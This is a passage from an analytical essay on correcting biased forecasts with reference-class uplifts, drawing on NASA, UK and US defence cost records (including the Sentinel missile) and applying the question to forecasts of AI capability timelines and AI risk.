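| GPM (rainfall) | 660.2 | 555.2 | 470.5 | −15.3% |
| OCO-2 (carbon dioxide) | 225.2 | 249.0 | 304.6 | +22.3% |
| SMAP (soil moisture) | 412.0 | 485.7 | 469.9 | −3.2% |
| MMS (Earth's magnetic field) | 741.0 | 857.3 | 962.3 | +12.2% |
| Astro-H (X-ray astronomy) | 30.0 | 44.9 | 51.0 | +13.5% |
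| OSIRIS-REx (asteroid sample) | 515.7 | 778.6 | 648.7 | −16.7% |
| CYGNSS (hurricane winds) | 125.0 | 152.8 | 90.1 | −41.0% |
| SAGE III (ozone) | 56.8 | 64.6 | 81.6 | +26.3% |
| All eight | 2,765.9 | 3,188.1 | 3,078.7 | −3.4% |

The eight missions together came in slightly under the later estimates, which is good for an agency that can move money between projects. Individual forecasts were much less accurate, and their errors had a standard deviation of 23 percentage points. Four of the eight missions went over their estimates, while a 70 percent level implies that two or three should. Well-calibrated estimates would produce at least four overruns about one time in five, so the sample can't show that they were badly calibrated.

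As with Norwegian roads, most of the cost growth came before the final commitment, so the errors would probably have shrunk between the two estimates even without the rule.

GAO's *NASA Acquisition Management* found that average cost growth had fallen to 3 percent by 2014, excluding the James Webb Space Telescope, whose cost had grown by billions of dollars. Excluding it is reasonable when judging a typical project, but not when asking whether the agency had enough money. The National Academies' *Powering Science* (2017) describes a policy of budgeting at the 70th percentile and holding reserves above the level of individual projects, which let managers move money to where they needed it. Results improved across the portfolio, and fewer programmes breached the legal limits on cost growth.

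### The British adjustments for realism

The UK Ministry of Defence has instead corrected its forecasts downward. Each year it published an Equipment Plan, which compared the forecast cost of its equipment over the next decade with the available budget. It reduced the forecast cost, partly through "adjustments for realism", because it reasoned that project teams overestimate how fast they will work and so spend less within the decade than they forecast. If ten projects are each forecast to spend £1 billion over the decade, and past projects suggest that a tenth of the work will slip beyond it, the ministry counts £9 billion without having to predict which projects will be late.

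This is a legitimate correction for optimism about time, and it can make a forecast of the decade's spending more accurate. But it doesn't make the projects cheaper. The £1 billion moves into year eleven or later, probably with extra costs from the delay. A plan that counts on projects running late will also go over budget if they run on time.

The National Audit Office's *The Equipment Plan 2021 to 2031* (2022) reports that reductions of this and other kinds totalled £22 billion, or 9 percent of the forecast before adjustment. The ministry had a budget of £238 billion and expected £4.3 billion to spare. Without the reductions, the plan would have been nearly £18 billion over budget. The National Audit Office criticised over-optimistic assumptions about future budgets, costs and savings targets.

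The next plan covered some 1,800 projects and showed a surplus of £2.6 billion, about 1 percent of the budget. The National Audit Office said in *The Equipment Plan 2022 to 2032* that the plan still rested on optimistic assumptions. A year later, the ministry forecast a shortfall of £16.9 billion. The National Audit Office reported in *Equipment Plan 2023 to 2033* that forecast costs had risen by 27 percent and the budget by 19 percent. Much of the rise in costs came from nuclear programmes and some from inflation, so the adjustments didn't cause the whole shortfall. But a surplus of 1 percent, after an adjustment of 9 percent the year before, left very little room for costs to rise.

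### How independent estimates work

The Pentagon's main case-by-case correction is an independent estimate by its Office of Cost Assessment and Program Evaluation. The 2009 act gave the office its present form, though the Pentagon had used independent estimates since the 1970s.

Its analysts divide a weapon into parts, such as engine, airframe and software, and look for earlier systems with known costs. For example, they may fit a formula that relates the cost of past engines to their thrust and apply it to the new engine. They also allow for learning, since the hundredth aircraft usually takes fewer hours to build than the first. The official who approves the programme then sees the office's estimate alongside the service's own.

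The method takes an outside view of prices but largely an inside view of what the Pentagon is buying, because analysts start from a technical description that the programme's own staff prepare. If that description says the engine will weigh two tonnes and it ends up weighing three, even a good formula will give the price of a two-tonne engine. Independent analysts can therefore remove some of the shared bias b in the earlier error formula, but not the part that comes from the programme's own documents.

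The Congressional Budget Office does something similar for ships. It re-prices the Navy's long-term shipbuilding plans using the cost per ton of comparable ships, then adjusts for the number built and for shipyard costs that rise faster than general inflation. In 2020 the Navy expected its first ten Constellation-class frigates to cost $8.7 billion, while the Congressional Budget Office estimated $12.3 billion, about 40 percent more. It noted that the Navy's figure would make the frigate one of the cheapest surface warships per ton in half a century.

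In November 2025, after years of design instability, the Navy cut the programme from 20 ships to two, so there is no final cost to check the estimates against. The cut is consistent with the outside view, which suggested that the Navy had underestimated the work, but it doesn't show whether ten ships would have cost $12.3 billion or much more.

### The Sentinel missile

The Sentinel is a land-based nuclear missile that will replace the US Air Force's Minuteman III. It is a useful test of independent cost estimates because the Pentagon had one and used it.

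| Date | Estimated cost of buying the system | Prices |
|---|---|---|
| 2016, Air Force | about $62 billion | including expected inflation |
| 2016, Pentagon cost office | about $85 billion | including expected inflation |
| September 2020, approved baseline | about $78 billion | 2020 |
| July 2024, after review | $140.9 billion | 2020 |

In 2016 the Pentagon adopted the cost office's figure, which was 37 percent above the Air Force's. The office's next estimate, in 2020, was about $96 billion with inflation included, roughly equivalent to the approved baseline of $78 billion in 2020 prices. It also put the lifetime cost of buying and operating the missiles at $264 billion, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The office's 2016 estimate was a large improvement on the Air Force's, but its 2020 estimate was still far too low.

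In January 2024 the Air Force told Congress that the cost per missile had risen by at least 37 percent, from $118 million to $162 million in 2020 dollars (Congressional Research Service, *Defense Primer*). After a six-month review, the Pentagon estimated that a modified programme would cost $140.9 billion, 81 percent above the baseline (Defense-Aerospace, *GAO report shows Minuteman III may remain in service until 2050*).

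A blanket uplift would have come closer. Adding RAND's average of 46 percent to the baseline gives $114 billion, and adding the British Treasury's 66 percent for unusual civil engineering gives $129 billion. The overrun shows that the independent analysts had not allowed for a fairly ordinary amount of defence cost growth, but, as with Stuttgart 21, one large overrun is weak evidence for uplifts in general.

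Officials say the Sentinel missile itself didn't cause the overrun. *Air Force May Buy Land for 120 New Sentinel ICBM Silos* (Hadley, 2026) reports that the Air Force had hoped to reuse much of the Minuteman infrastructure but found a lot of it too old or too expensive to upgrade. The Minuteman system has more than 600 facilities across five states, including silos and command bunkers. An analyst who compared the Sentinel only with earlier missiles would have used the wrong reference class for a large part of the work.

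The $140.9 billion may not be a good forecast either. In spring 2025, after the review, the Air Force decided to build new silos instead of refurbishing the old ones, hoping to control costs. It plans 450 silos, and by October 2026 it was considering buying land for up to 120 of them. GAO's *Intercontinental Ballistic Missile Modernization Faces Critical Risks and Opportunities* (2026) says the programme will cost at least $141 billion but that costs remain uncertain. The first flight is now planned for March 2028, about four years late, and the Air Force may have to keep the Minuteman III until 2050, 14 years longer than planned.

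The Pentagon withdrew the Sentinel's Milestone B approval after the overrun, and the Air Force has been preparing to regain it. In February 2026 officials promised a new cost estimate by the end of the year (Defense One, *Cost estimate for new Sentinel ICBM plan won’t arrive until year’s end*, 2026) and still expected to deploy the missile in the early 2030s (Losey, *US Air Force sees early 2030s rollout for revamped Sentinel nuclear missile*, 2026). The estimate wasn't ready in September (Aviation Week, *USAF Sentinel Design Matures And Tests Continue Ahead Of Key Decision*). On 5 December, Wolfe reported that the new approval was close (*As Clock Ticks Down on 2026, Sentinel EMD Re-Certification Near, Official Says*, 2026).

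### Did any reform reduce cost growth?

As deputy defence secretary in 1969, David Packard set up a system in which senior Pentagon officials review each major programme before it moves to the next phase. In 1986 he chaired a presidential commission, known as the Packard Commission, that recommended further changes to defence purchasing.

The later reforms seem to have failed. In *The Impact of the Packard Commission's Recommendations on Reducing Cost Overruns*, Christensen, Searle and Vickery compared defence contracts from before and after the Pentagon acted on the commission's advice, and found that average overruns did not fall. They measured overruns on individual contracts, so their data could have missed the benefit of a reform that made initial programme estimates more realistic. But they cited a similar finding by Drezner and colleagues for whole programmes.

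The 1969 reform did better. In *Cost Growth, Acquisition Policy, and Budget Climate* (2016), David McNicol, an economist at the Institute for Defense Analyses, which does research for the Pentagon, studied 151 programmes approved from 1970 to 2007. McNicol divided those years into five periods with different approval rules and examined growth in programme unit cost, which is the total cost of developing and buying a system divided by the number bought. McNicol found that the changes in policy had no substantial or consistent effect.

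That comparison couldn't test the 1969 reform, because it had no programmes from the 1960s. After adding them, McNicol concluded in 2018 that the reform had lowered average unit-cost growth, which stayed near the lower level until 2009 once he allowed for budget conditions. But Drezner and colleagues saw no significant change across the same break, possibly because tight budgets in the 1970s hid the improvement in their averages. Either way, there is little evidence that the many reforms after 1969 reduced cost growth further.

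The Pentagon's newer "middle tier" route, for rapid prototypes and quick purchases, requires programmes to aim to finish within five years, which in principle leaves less time for costs to grow. But GAO found that 18 of the 40 large programmes on this route between 2018 and 2025 started with immature technology. One of them, an augmented-reality headset for soldiers, ended after seven years, leaving almost 10,000 headsets that the Army will not issue. A time limit can't make difficult technology arrive sooner, and it may encourage sponsors to say that the technology is nearly ready.

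### Tight budgets and low estimates

McNicol found that the budget climate had a large effect on cost growth, while policy had almost none. Costs later grew much more in programmes approved when defence money was scarce than in those approved when it was plentiful. The table gives average unit-cost growth for 156 completed programmes.

| Approved in | Scarce money | Plentiful money |
|---|---|---|
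| 1965–1986 | 46% | 18% |
| 1987–2009 | 37% | 2% |

The likely explanation is competition for funding. Suppose the Army can afford $10 billion of new programmes and has two candidates that will cost $7 billion each. Only one can start if the estimates are honest, but both can if each sponsor claims $5 billion. By the time the true cost appears, each programme has contracts, jobs and supporters in Congress. The Army may then buy fewer weapons or build them more slowly, and either choice raises the cost per weapon.

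Other differences between the periods could also explain part of the gap. Programmes approved late in the second period that had already finished were probably quicker and simpler than the rest, so the 2 percent figure is probably too low.

Some of the cost growth may also come from capability that the services added later. A service might win approval for a basic aircraft when budgets are tight, then add the radar it had wanted all along when funding rises. To study this possibility, the Institute for Defense Analyses compared unit-cost growth in programmes that did and didn't have a funding boom after approval. Examining the changes to each programme would have taken far more resources than it had.

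These results suggest that an uplift should vary with the budget climate. Suppose the Pentagon had used the 1965–1986 record to correct cost forecasts for programmes approved in 1987–2009. Separate uplifts of 46 percent for lean years and 18 percent for generous ones would have left costs 6 and 14 percent below the corrected forecasts. A single uplift of 32 percent, halfway between the two, would have left costs 4 percent above forecast for programmes from lean years and 23 percent below for those from generous years. Separate uplifts would therefore have cut the average miss from about 13 percent to 10. The gain is modest because cost growth was lower in both climates in the second period, but separate uplifts need no extra information, since officials know the state of the budget when they approve a programme.

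### When officials see the right number and carry on

The independent office advises, but senior officials decide, and because the budget is limited, accepting a higher cost estimate usually means cutting or cancelling something else. GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's budget process requires programmes to secure long-term funding early, even before they know what the military needs. At that stage, an independent analyst has no reliable design on which to base an estimate.

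Under the American Nunn-McCurdy Act, a programme is in critical breach when its unit cost rises at least 25 percent above its current baseline or 50 percent above its original one. The defence secretary must then end the programme or certify, among other things, that it is essential to national security and has no cheaper alternative. The Pentagon certified the Sentinel in 2024 despite the 81 percent increase. If officials will accept almost any price for a nuclear missile, a more accurate estimate in 2020 might have changed the budget but probably not the decision to build it.

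The law also acts late. The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Cost Overruns and The Nunn-McCurdy Act* reports that some analysts say most cost growth has historically occurred in the development phase after Milestone B. By the time a breach appears, the government may have spent billions, which makes cancelling harder. An Air Force official recommended cancelling the control system for GPS satellites only after 13 years of development and more than $7 billion.

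Cancellations also distort the cost record, because a failed programme can look like a saving in total costs. When the Army ended its M-10 Booker combat vehicle, the programme's estimated cost fell by 62 percent.

Reserves disappear for more practical reasons. Congress usually gives the Pentagon two years to commit research money and three for most equipment purchases, after which the authority to commit it expires. A manager holding $18 million for a test failure that hasn't happened may therefore have to find another use for it or lose it. In a tight year, uncommitted money is also the easiest to cut, because cutting it doesn't immediately stop any work.

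Contractors hold their own reserves, but there is little sign that they size them according to risk. Across hundreds of American defence contracts from 1975 to 1998, the typical reserve, as a share of the budget, differed between the Army, Navy and Air Force but not significantly between development and production, although development is usually much less predictable. Some analysts have proposed basing reserves on the recorded cost growth of similar programmes, as in reference class forecasting. Headquarters would still have to keep the money out of reach of both programme managers and officials looking for cuts.

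## Can a standard correction be applied to forecasts of when AI will reach a given ability?

A standard correction works only if past errors ran mostly in one direction and stayed about the same size. Rail cost estimates come close to this, since most are too low, but forecasts of AI abilities don't. Forecasters have mostly expected AI to reach a given test score later than it did, while companies and AI users have often expected practical results sooner than they came. Both errors have changed in size within a few years, and in the error formula given earlier, that change counts fully against a uniform correction.

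### Test scores that came early

The best record of AI forecasts is for benchmarks, fixed sets of questions or tasks that researchers use to score AI systems. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best score any system would have on four benchmarks each June from 2022 to 2025. Professional forecasters made their predictions on Hypermind, a platform that pays for accuracy.

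*AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) compared the contest's first predictions with the results. The largest miss was on MATH, a set of competition problems. The best system scored 6.9 percent when the contest opened, and forecasters expected 12.7 percent by June 2022, but the result was 50.3 percent. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, they expected 57 percent and the result was about 68 percent. Both results were far out in the tails of their predictions. Progress was somewhat faster than they expected on a video benchmark and somewhat slower on images altered to fool the system.

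Careless forecasting doesn't explain the miss on MATH. Steinhardt also paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record, to predict the 2026 score. The group gave only about a one-in-four chance that the 2026 score would be higher than 50.3 percent, the score reached in 2022.

The scoring date mattered a great deal, though. The 50.3 percent came from the Minerva model, whose results appeared on 30 June 2022, the day the forecasts fell due. The best earlier score was about 7 percent, so the 12.7 percent forecast would have been too high if Steinhardt had chosen 29 June.

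Measuring how long AI took to reach a score avoids some of this problem. The time factor is the actual time divided by the forecast time, so 1.2 means AI took 20 percent longer than forecast and 0.5 means it took half as long. The Hypermind forecasters expected a MATH score of a little over 50 percent in June 2025, nearly four years after they made the forecast. AI systems almost reached that score in under 11 months, a time factor of about 0.23.

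The bias then shrank quickly among the better forecasters. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023) scored predictions that he and others made in summer 2022 for June 2023. The MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his own forecast and the MMLU result at the 66th, about what an unbiased forecaster would see. The crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, did slightly better. The Hypermind forecasters again forecast much too low a score on MMLU.

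Forecasts may have improved partly because people had read about the first miss. In a tournament later in 2022, one participant cited Steinhardt's figures as "a warning to not underestimate future progress". Publicizing a bias can reduce it, and an analyst who then applied the old correction factor would correct for the same error twice.

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) with 169 subject experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in earlier contests). The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities they had assigned to what later happened.

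| Outcome | Superforecasters | Subject experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score reached | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score reached | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY (reading comprehension) score reached | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

These four errors are closer to one mistake than to four separate ones, because all four outcomes depended on the same rapid improvement in language models. The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also expected machines to capture at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually did. A single correction for technology forecasts would have moved either the AI forecasts or the climate forecasts the wrong way.

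Pooling also hides errors in forecasts about AI. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, scored 69 questions and found no overall bias. But the forecasters had underestimated benchmark scores and overestimated computing power and the number of new research papers. Prieto doubted that some of these questions measured AI progress, since the supercomputers in one ranking mostly run physical simulations. Still, an analyst who derived one correction from all 69 questions would have changed nothing, leaving the benchmark forecasts too low.

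By 2025, even the bias in forecasts of benchmark scores was hard to detect. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports a survey of 421 people, most of them early in their careers, who predicted year-end scores on five benchmarks. The last column of the table adds a time factor, which assumes that each score rose evenly through the year.

| Benchmark | Starting score | Median forecast | Result | Time factor |
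|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning engineering) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.94 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 1.27 |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 0.57 |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 0.74 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 0.98 |

The median factor is 0.94, compared with 0.23 for MATH. Part of the change may come from who answered, because half of these forecasters expected machines to outdo humans at every task by 2030, and people who expect fast progress are less likely to underestimate it. The factors also depend on the starting point. A new model raised the SWE-bench score to 71.7 percent around the time of the survey, and starting from that score changes the time factor from 1.27 to 1.8.

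### Mathematics leaves its own record behind

Open problems in mathematics have a much longer history than any benchmark, but that history was a poor guide to recent progress. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) counts 32 of the 100 open problems that mathematicians discuss most, judged by how often papers mention them, as resolved in the previous six months. The earlier record for a whole year was four, so a forecaster who assumed that every year would match the record would have expected two in six months, a sixteenth of the actual number.

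Nobody had made dated forecasts for all of these problems, so the count can't be used to calculate a time factor. It does show that a class average can fail badly when the process behind it changes. The British road data came from 977 projects built in broadly similar ways, while almost all the solved problems on record were solved by mathematicians working without capable AI.

A newer reference class is AI attempts at open math problems, but the success rate depends on which problems people choose. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI's model produced results on 372 of about 4,000 major open problems, or 9 percent, and that the company's earlier announcement had a rate of 45 percent. Someone forecasting whether AI will solve a particular problem next year could defend either figure as the base rate, and would also have to allow for better models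 by then.

### Promises that ran late

Forecasts of AI products have tended to fail the other way, by being too early. In September 2012 Google co-founder Sergey Brin said that ordinary people would be able to use self-driving cars within five years. Google's project, by then a separate company called Waymo, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in October 2020, a time factor of 1.6, and only in Phoenix, Arizona. In April 2019 Elon Musk said that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Tesla began a small service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025.

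Both men were promoting their own companies, so honest optimism is as hard to tell from salesmanship here as in a tram company's business case. People also remember these promises because they failed, so a fair time factor for AI products would need a list of all the dated promises, including those that companies kept.

Predictions of human-level AI have a long history of failure. In 1965 Herbert Simon, a founder of the field, wrote that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within 20 years. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) examined 95 dated predictions of human-level AI. More than a third put it 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Experts gave much the same answers as non-experts, and then-current predictions looked like the ones that had already failed.

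Extending Simon's forecast by 20 percent wouldn't have corrected it, since more than three times the period he predicted has already passed. But the record is also one-sided, as a railway database would be if it left out every finished line. As long as human-level AI hasn't arrived, every prediction that comes due has to be too early, and predictions that were too late can't be identified until it arrives.

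Users can also be too optimistic about tools they already have. METR, a research organisation that measures AI abilities, ran a trial in early 2025 with 16 experienced open-source programmers. The programmers listed 246 tasks, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. They expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, but tasks took 19 percent longer when they could use it.

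In its February update, METR (2026) reported on a second experiment. For programmers who had also taken part in the first, tasks took 18 percent less time with AI, with an uncertainty range from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. For new recruits the saving was 4 percent. METR thinks the true savings were larger, because 30 to 50 percent of the programmers had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. So the original expectation of a 24 percent saving was clearly wrong for the tools of early 2025 but may have been about right a year later. A fixed percentage correction has a weak basis if better tools can remove the optimistic bias within a year.

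Programmers' own impressions have become more favourable. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Of the groups surveyed, METR's staff reported the smallest gains in the value of their work, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial.

The most detailed AI scenario with dated predictions, *AI 2027*, was also too fast at first. Published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo and others at the AI Futures Project, it describes AI taking over software work and then AI research itself during 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared the scenario's numbers for 2025 with events and found that progress had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised this to about 75 percent, a time factor of 1.33. Forecasters rarely publish scores for their own work,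 but these two also chose how to weight the categories, and averaging over individual predictions gave a higher figure than averaging over categories.

### Surveys and revised forecasts

Most forecasts of the largest milestones have not come due, so researchers can only track how they change. Since 2016, Katja Grace and colleagues have several times surveyed people who publish at the main AI conferences. In one forecast that has resolved, respondents to the first survey expected AI to be able to write a high-school essay by 2026. ChatGPT could do so passably in late 2022, after about 6.5 years instead of 10, a time factor of roughly 0.65.

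In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 researchers when unaided machines would outperform humans at every task (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). The combined answer gave a 50 percent chance by 2047, 13 years earlier than in the previous year's survey. The corresponding date for every occupation becoming fully automatable was 2116. A machine that beats people at every task should be able to do every job, so most of that 69-year gap must come from how the questions were worded. Lengthening the forecast period to 2047 by rail's 20 percent would delay the date by only about five years.

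The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament shows a similar gap between groups. According to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines*, the median superforecaster expected advanced AI in 2060 and the median subject expert in 2046, with 90 percent ranges covering about 70 years or more. Since superforecasters had also done worse on the benchmarks, an analyst might have moved their AI dates earlier.

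That rule looks less safe now. The Institute has since set up a standing panel, which *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes as including highly cited AI scientists, economists, technical staff at AI companies and policy specialists, alongside superforecasters. One question was when AI will forecast better than the best humans. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2033, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. This is a different question, and superforecasters know its subject unusually well, but a correction based on the type of forecaster would have moved the earliest of the three dates earlier still.

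The AI Futures Project revises its dates every few months. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An Automated Coder is an AI so useful that a leading company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, moved their dates slightly earlier again, relying less on benchmarks and more on how much AI speeds up programmers. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all forecast that a stronger milestone, AI that could replace a company's entire human research staff, would probably arrive in 2027. In August Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given that milestone a 50 percent chance of arriving by the end of 2028.

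The November change came mostly from one piece of evidence. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, and said that anything from 1.3 to 3 times wouldn't surprise it. Lifland and colleagues calculated that the part of this speed-up due to AI was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. The scenario's numerical predictions for 2025 had therefore been too fast, while its prediction of AI-driven acceleration in 2026 had been too slow.

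A revision is weak evidence of bias because nobody yet knows whether the new date is better than the old one. Revisions can suggest bias if they always go the same way, because a forecaster who expects to move a date earlier next quarter should move it now. An unbiased forecaster's revisions should therefore be about as likely to go later as earlier. Kokotajlo's dates moved later between the scenario and the end of 2025, and earlier in 2026, which is roughly what a forecaster responding to news would do.

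Forecasts of METR's time horizon can go from looking too fast to looking too slow within months. The time horizon is the length of software task, measured by how long a human expert would need, that an AI completes about half the time. In August 2025, Greenblatt noted in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) that he had thought an eight-hour horizon plausible by then, but it had not arrived. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, forecast a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80th percentile of 40 hours. Seven weeks later METR estimated a new model's horizon at about 12 hours, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called her software forecasts much too conservative.

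If the horizon kept doubling every 135 days, as Greenblatt estimated for 2025, 12 hours in February would become about 65 hours by the end of December. Her forecast may be hard to score because the tasks had become too easy to separate the best models, and the 95 percent range around the 12-hour estimate ran from about 5 to 66 hours.

### One five-year forecast, five corrections

Suppose a government adviser forecasts on 1 January 2027 that AI will reach some ability in five years, on 1 January 2032. The table applies the time factors from finished cases and the median rail delay of 20 percent to this forecast.

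| Reference class | Time factor | Corrected wait | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH forecasts of 2021 | 0.23 | 1.1 years | early 2028 |
| Five benchmarks in the 2025 survey | 0.94 | 4.7 years | late 2031 |
| Rail projects | 1.20 | 6.0 years | start of 2033 |
| First-year numbers in *AI 2027* | 1.33 | 6.7 years | late 2033 |
| Google's self-driving cars | 1.60 | 8.0 years | start of 2035 |

The adviser can move the date four years earlier or three years later, depending on the class, and can defend every row. The first two rows are more relevant if the ability is a test score, and the last row is more relevant if it is a service that the public can buy. It makes no sense to multiply the rail factor by the MATH factor to allow for both kinds of error, which would give 1.4 years, because each factor already measures the whole error in its class.

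Averaging the four AI rows doesn't solve the problem. On the logarithmic scale used earlier for costs, the factors have a spread of about 0.9, compared with about 0.35 for rail costs. Four hand-picked cases are not a proper sample, but if the real spread is close to that, a forecast corrected by the average would typically be wrong by a factor of about 2.5 either way, so a corrected forecast of five years could turn out to be two years or twelve.

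More fundamentally, rail may be a poor reference class for AI forecasts because the planning fallacy is about people planning their own work. Brin, Musk and METR's programmers were doing that, and all were too optimistic. The people forecasting MATH scores were predicting other people's work, and they wrongly expected a system scoring 7 percent to take years to reach 50 percent.

### The argument over reference classes

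People were arguing about which reference class AI belongs to well before there were many forecasts to score. In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson put the arrival of machine intelligence in a class with the arrival of farming and of industry. He estimated that each of those had made the world economy grow at least 60 times faster, and he expected machine intelligence to speed up growth by a similar factor. In a 2010 post on the forum LessWrong, a writer using the name taw put the same expectation in the class of beliefs that a new world is coming, good or evil, and said that all of them had failed. Both took an outside view, but their choice of class led them to opposite conclusions.

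Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had debated Hanson on the subject, objected to this use of the method in *Outside View as Conversation-Halter* (2010). The experiments behind the outside view involve tasks much like ones people have done before, such as finishing coursework. He thought those results were weak evidence about something that works differently from every earlier case, and that naming a reference class often ends an argument about causes too early.

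One reply is to use several reference classes at once, as Tom Davidson did in a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety research. He ignored the details of AI progress and treated each year of research as another attempt at an ambitious goal. He set the chance of success per attempt from several kinds of precedent, such as ambitious technologies that scientists had thought feasible. His central estimate was an 8 percent chance of human-level AI by 2036, with a range of 1 to 18 percent. Averaging the classes stops any one from dominating, but the forecaster still has to choose the classes and their weights.

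Kokotajlo argued in *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021) that the term "outside view" had come to cover too many things, including extrapolating a trend, deferring to experts and dismissing an idea because it resembles science fiction. The evidence for reference class forecasting supports only some of these. He suggested that people name the specific method they are using.

The scored forecasts support the narrow versions of the outside view. In the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, individual superforecasters and experts did not beat a rule that extended the current trend, partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities. The MATH question also had a useful reference class. A reader of Steinhardt's first review pointed out that the best score on LAMBADA, an older language benchmark, had risen from 7.3 percent to 49 percent within a year of publication. A forecaster who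 had looked up how new benchmarks usually fare would have given a jump on MATH a higher probability.

There is no reference class for human-level AI, because that would require several finished cases of something similar. The outside view can still discourage certainty, as Davidson's wide range does, but it can't show whether a forecast of 2027 or 2047 is too early.

### Separate corrections, scored as they resolve

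Forecasters could start by correcting benchmark, deployment and economic questions separately. Benchmarks have the most data. A sensible method is to combine an extension of the recent trend with the median of several independent forecasts. Taking the median improved accuracy considerably in the 2022 tournament. Based on the 2025 results, any further correction should be close to zero, and applying the MATH factor of 0.23 would make most such forecasts much too early.

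Forecasts of when AI will be deployed probably need to be moved later, but nobody has a good estimate of by how much. The first step toward one is a register that records who made each promise, when, and what would count as keeping it. What counts matters because Waymo's eight-year figure is for a service in one city, and a national service would have taken longer.

Forecasts about the economy and public opinion have been wrong in both directions. In the 2025 survey, the median forecaster expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, and it reached $30.4 billion. Many respondents had assumed that revenue would keep growing two to three times a year, but it grew about 4.8 times. Respondents also expected 2 percent of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6 percent did. Forecasts on the economic questions in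 Prieto's earlier set, which included technology company values, were slightly too optimistic if they were biased at all. Revenue, productivity and public opinion may each need a separate record of past forecast errors.

The records will take time to become useful. With a spread of 0.9, 20 independent results would estimate the average time factor to within about 20 percent. But AI results are rarely independent, because one strong new model can settle a dozen benchmark questions in a week. Older results also become less relevant as forecasters and models change. A fair compromise would be to weight recent results more heavily and publish the factor with its uncertainty, so that nobody treats 0.94 as fixed.

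Some forecasts cannot be properly scored. The 2025 survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk rating for persuasion, but the company removed that category from its framework, so nobody could score the forecasts. Lifland and colleagues' date of 2027 assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown. If governments or companies do slow development and the ability arrives later, counting the delay as an ordinary forecasting error would build the effect of a policy decision into the correction applied to later forecasts. The same problem arises when a road project overruns because the client asked for an extra lane.

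## Can estimates of AI risk be corrected the same way?

Nobody can calculate an uplift for estimates of the chance that AI will wipe out or overpower humanity. There are no finished cases, so analysts cannot measure the size or direction of the average error.

Waiting for results would correct estimates of AI risk very slowly. Suppose one expert puts the risk at a constant 10 percent a year, another puts it at 0.1 percent, and a minister thinks each equally likely to be right. Every year without a catastrophe would count slightly against the first expert, but it would take about 22 such years before the second looked ten times as likely to be right as the first. A catastrophe would nearly settle the question in the first expert's favour, but too late to be useful.

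### How far apart the estimates are

In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 0.38 percent and domain experts put it at 3 percent, according to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*. The experts' figure comes from only about 30 AI specialists, as a write-up by Hadshar and the institute shows. Participants exchanged arguments for four months and were offered money for persuasive ones, but neither side changed the other's views much, according to *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025).

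The Forecasting Research Institute later brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI risk. The worried group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent, more than 160 times the sceptics' estimate of 0.12 percent. They looked for questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would change their minds most.

Short-term results have not yet shown which camp forecasts more accurately. After 38 of the tournament's questions had resolved, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy and their estimates of long-term risk. Karger and colleagues also found that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not the near future. If both camps expect much the same next year, the results can't show which is right.

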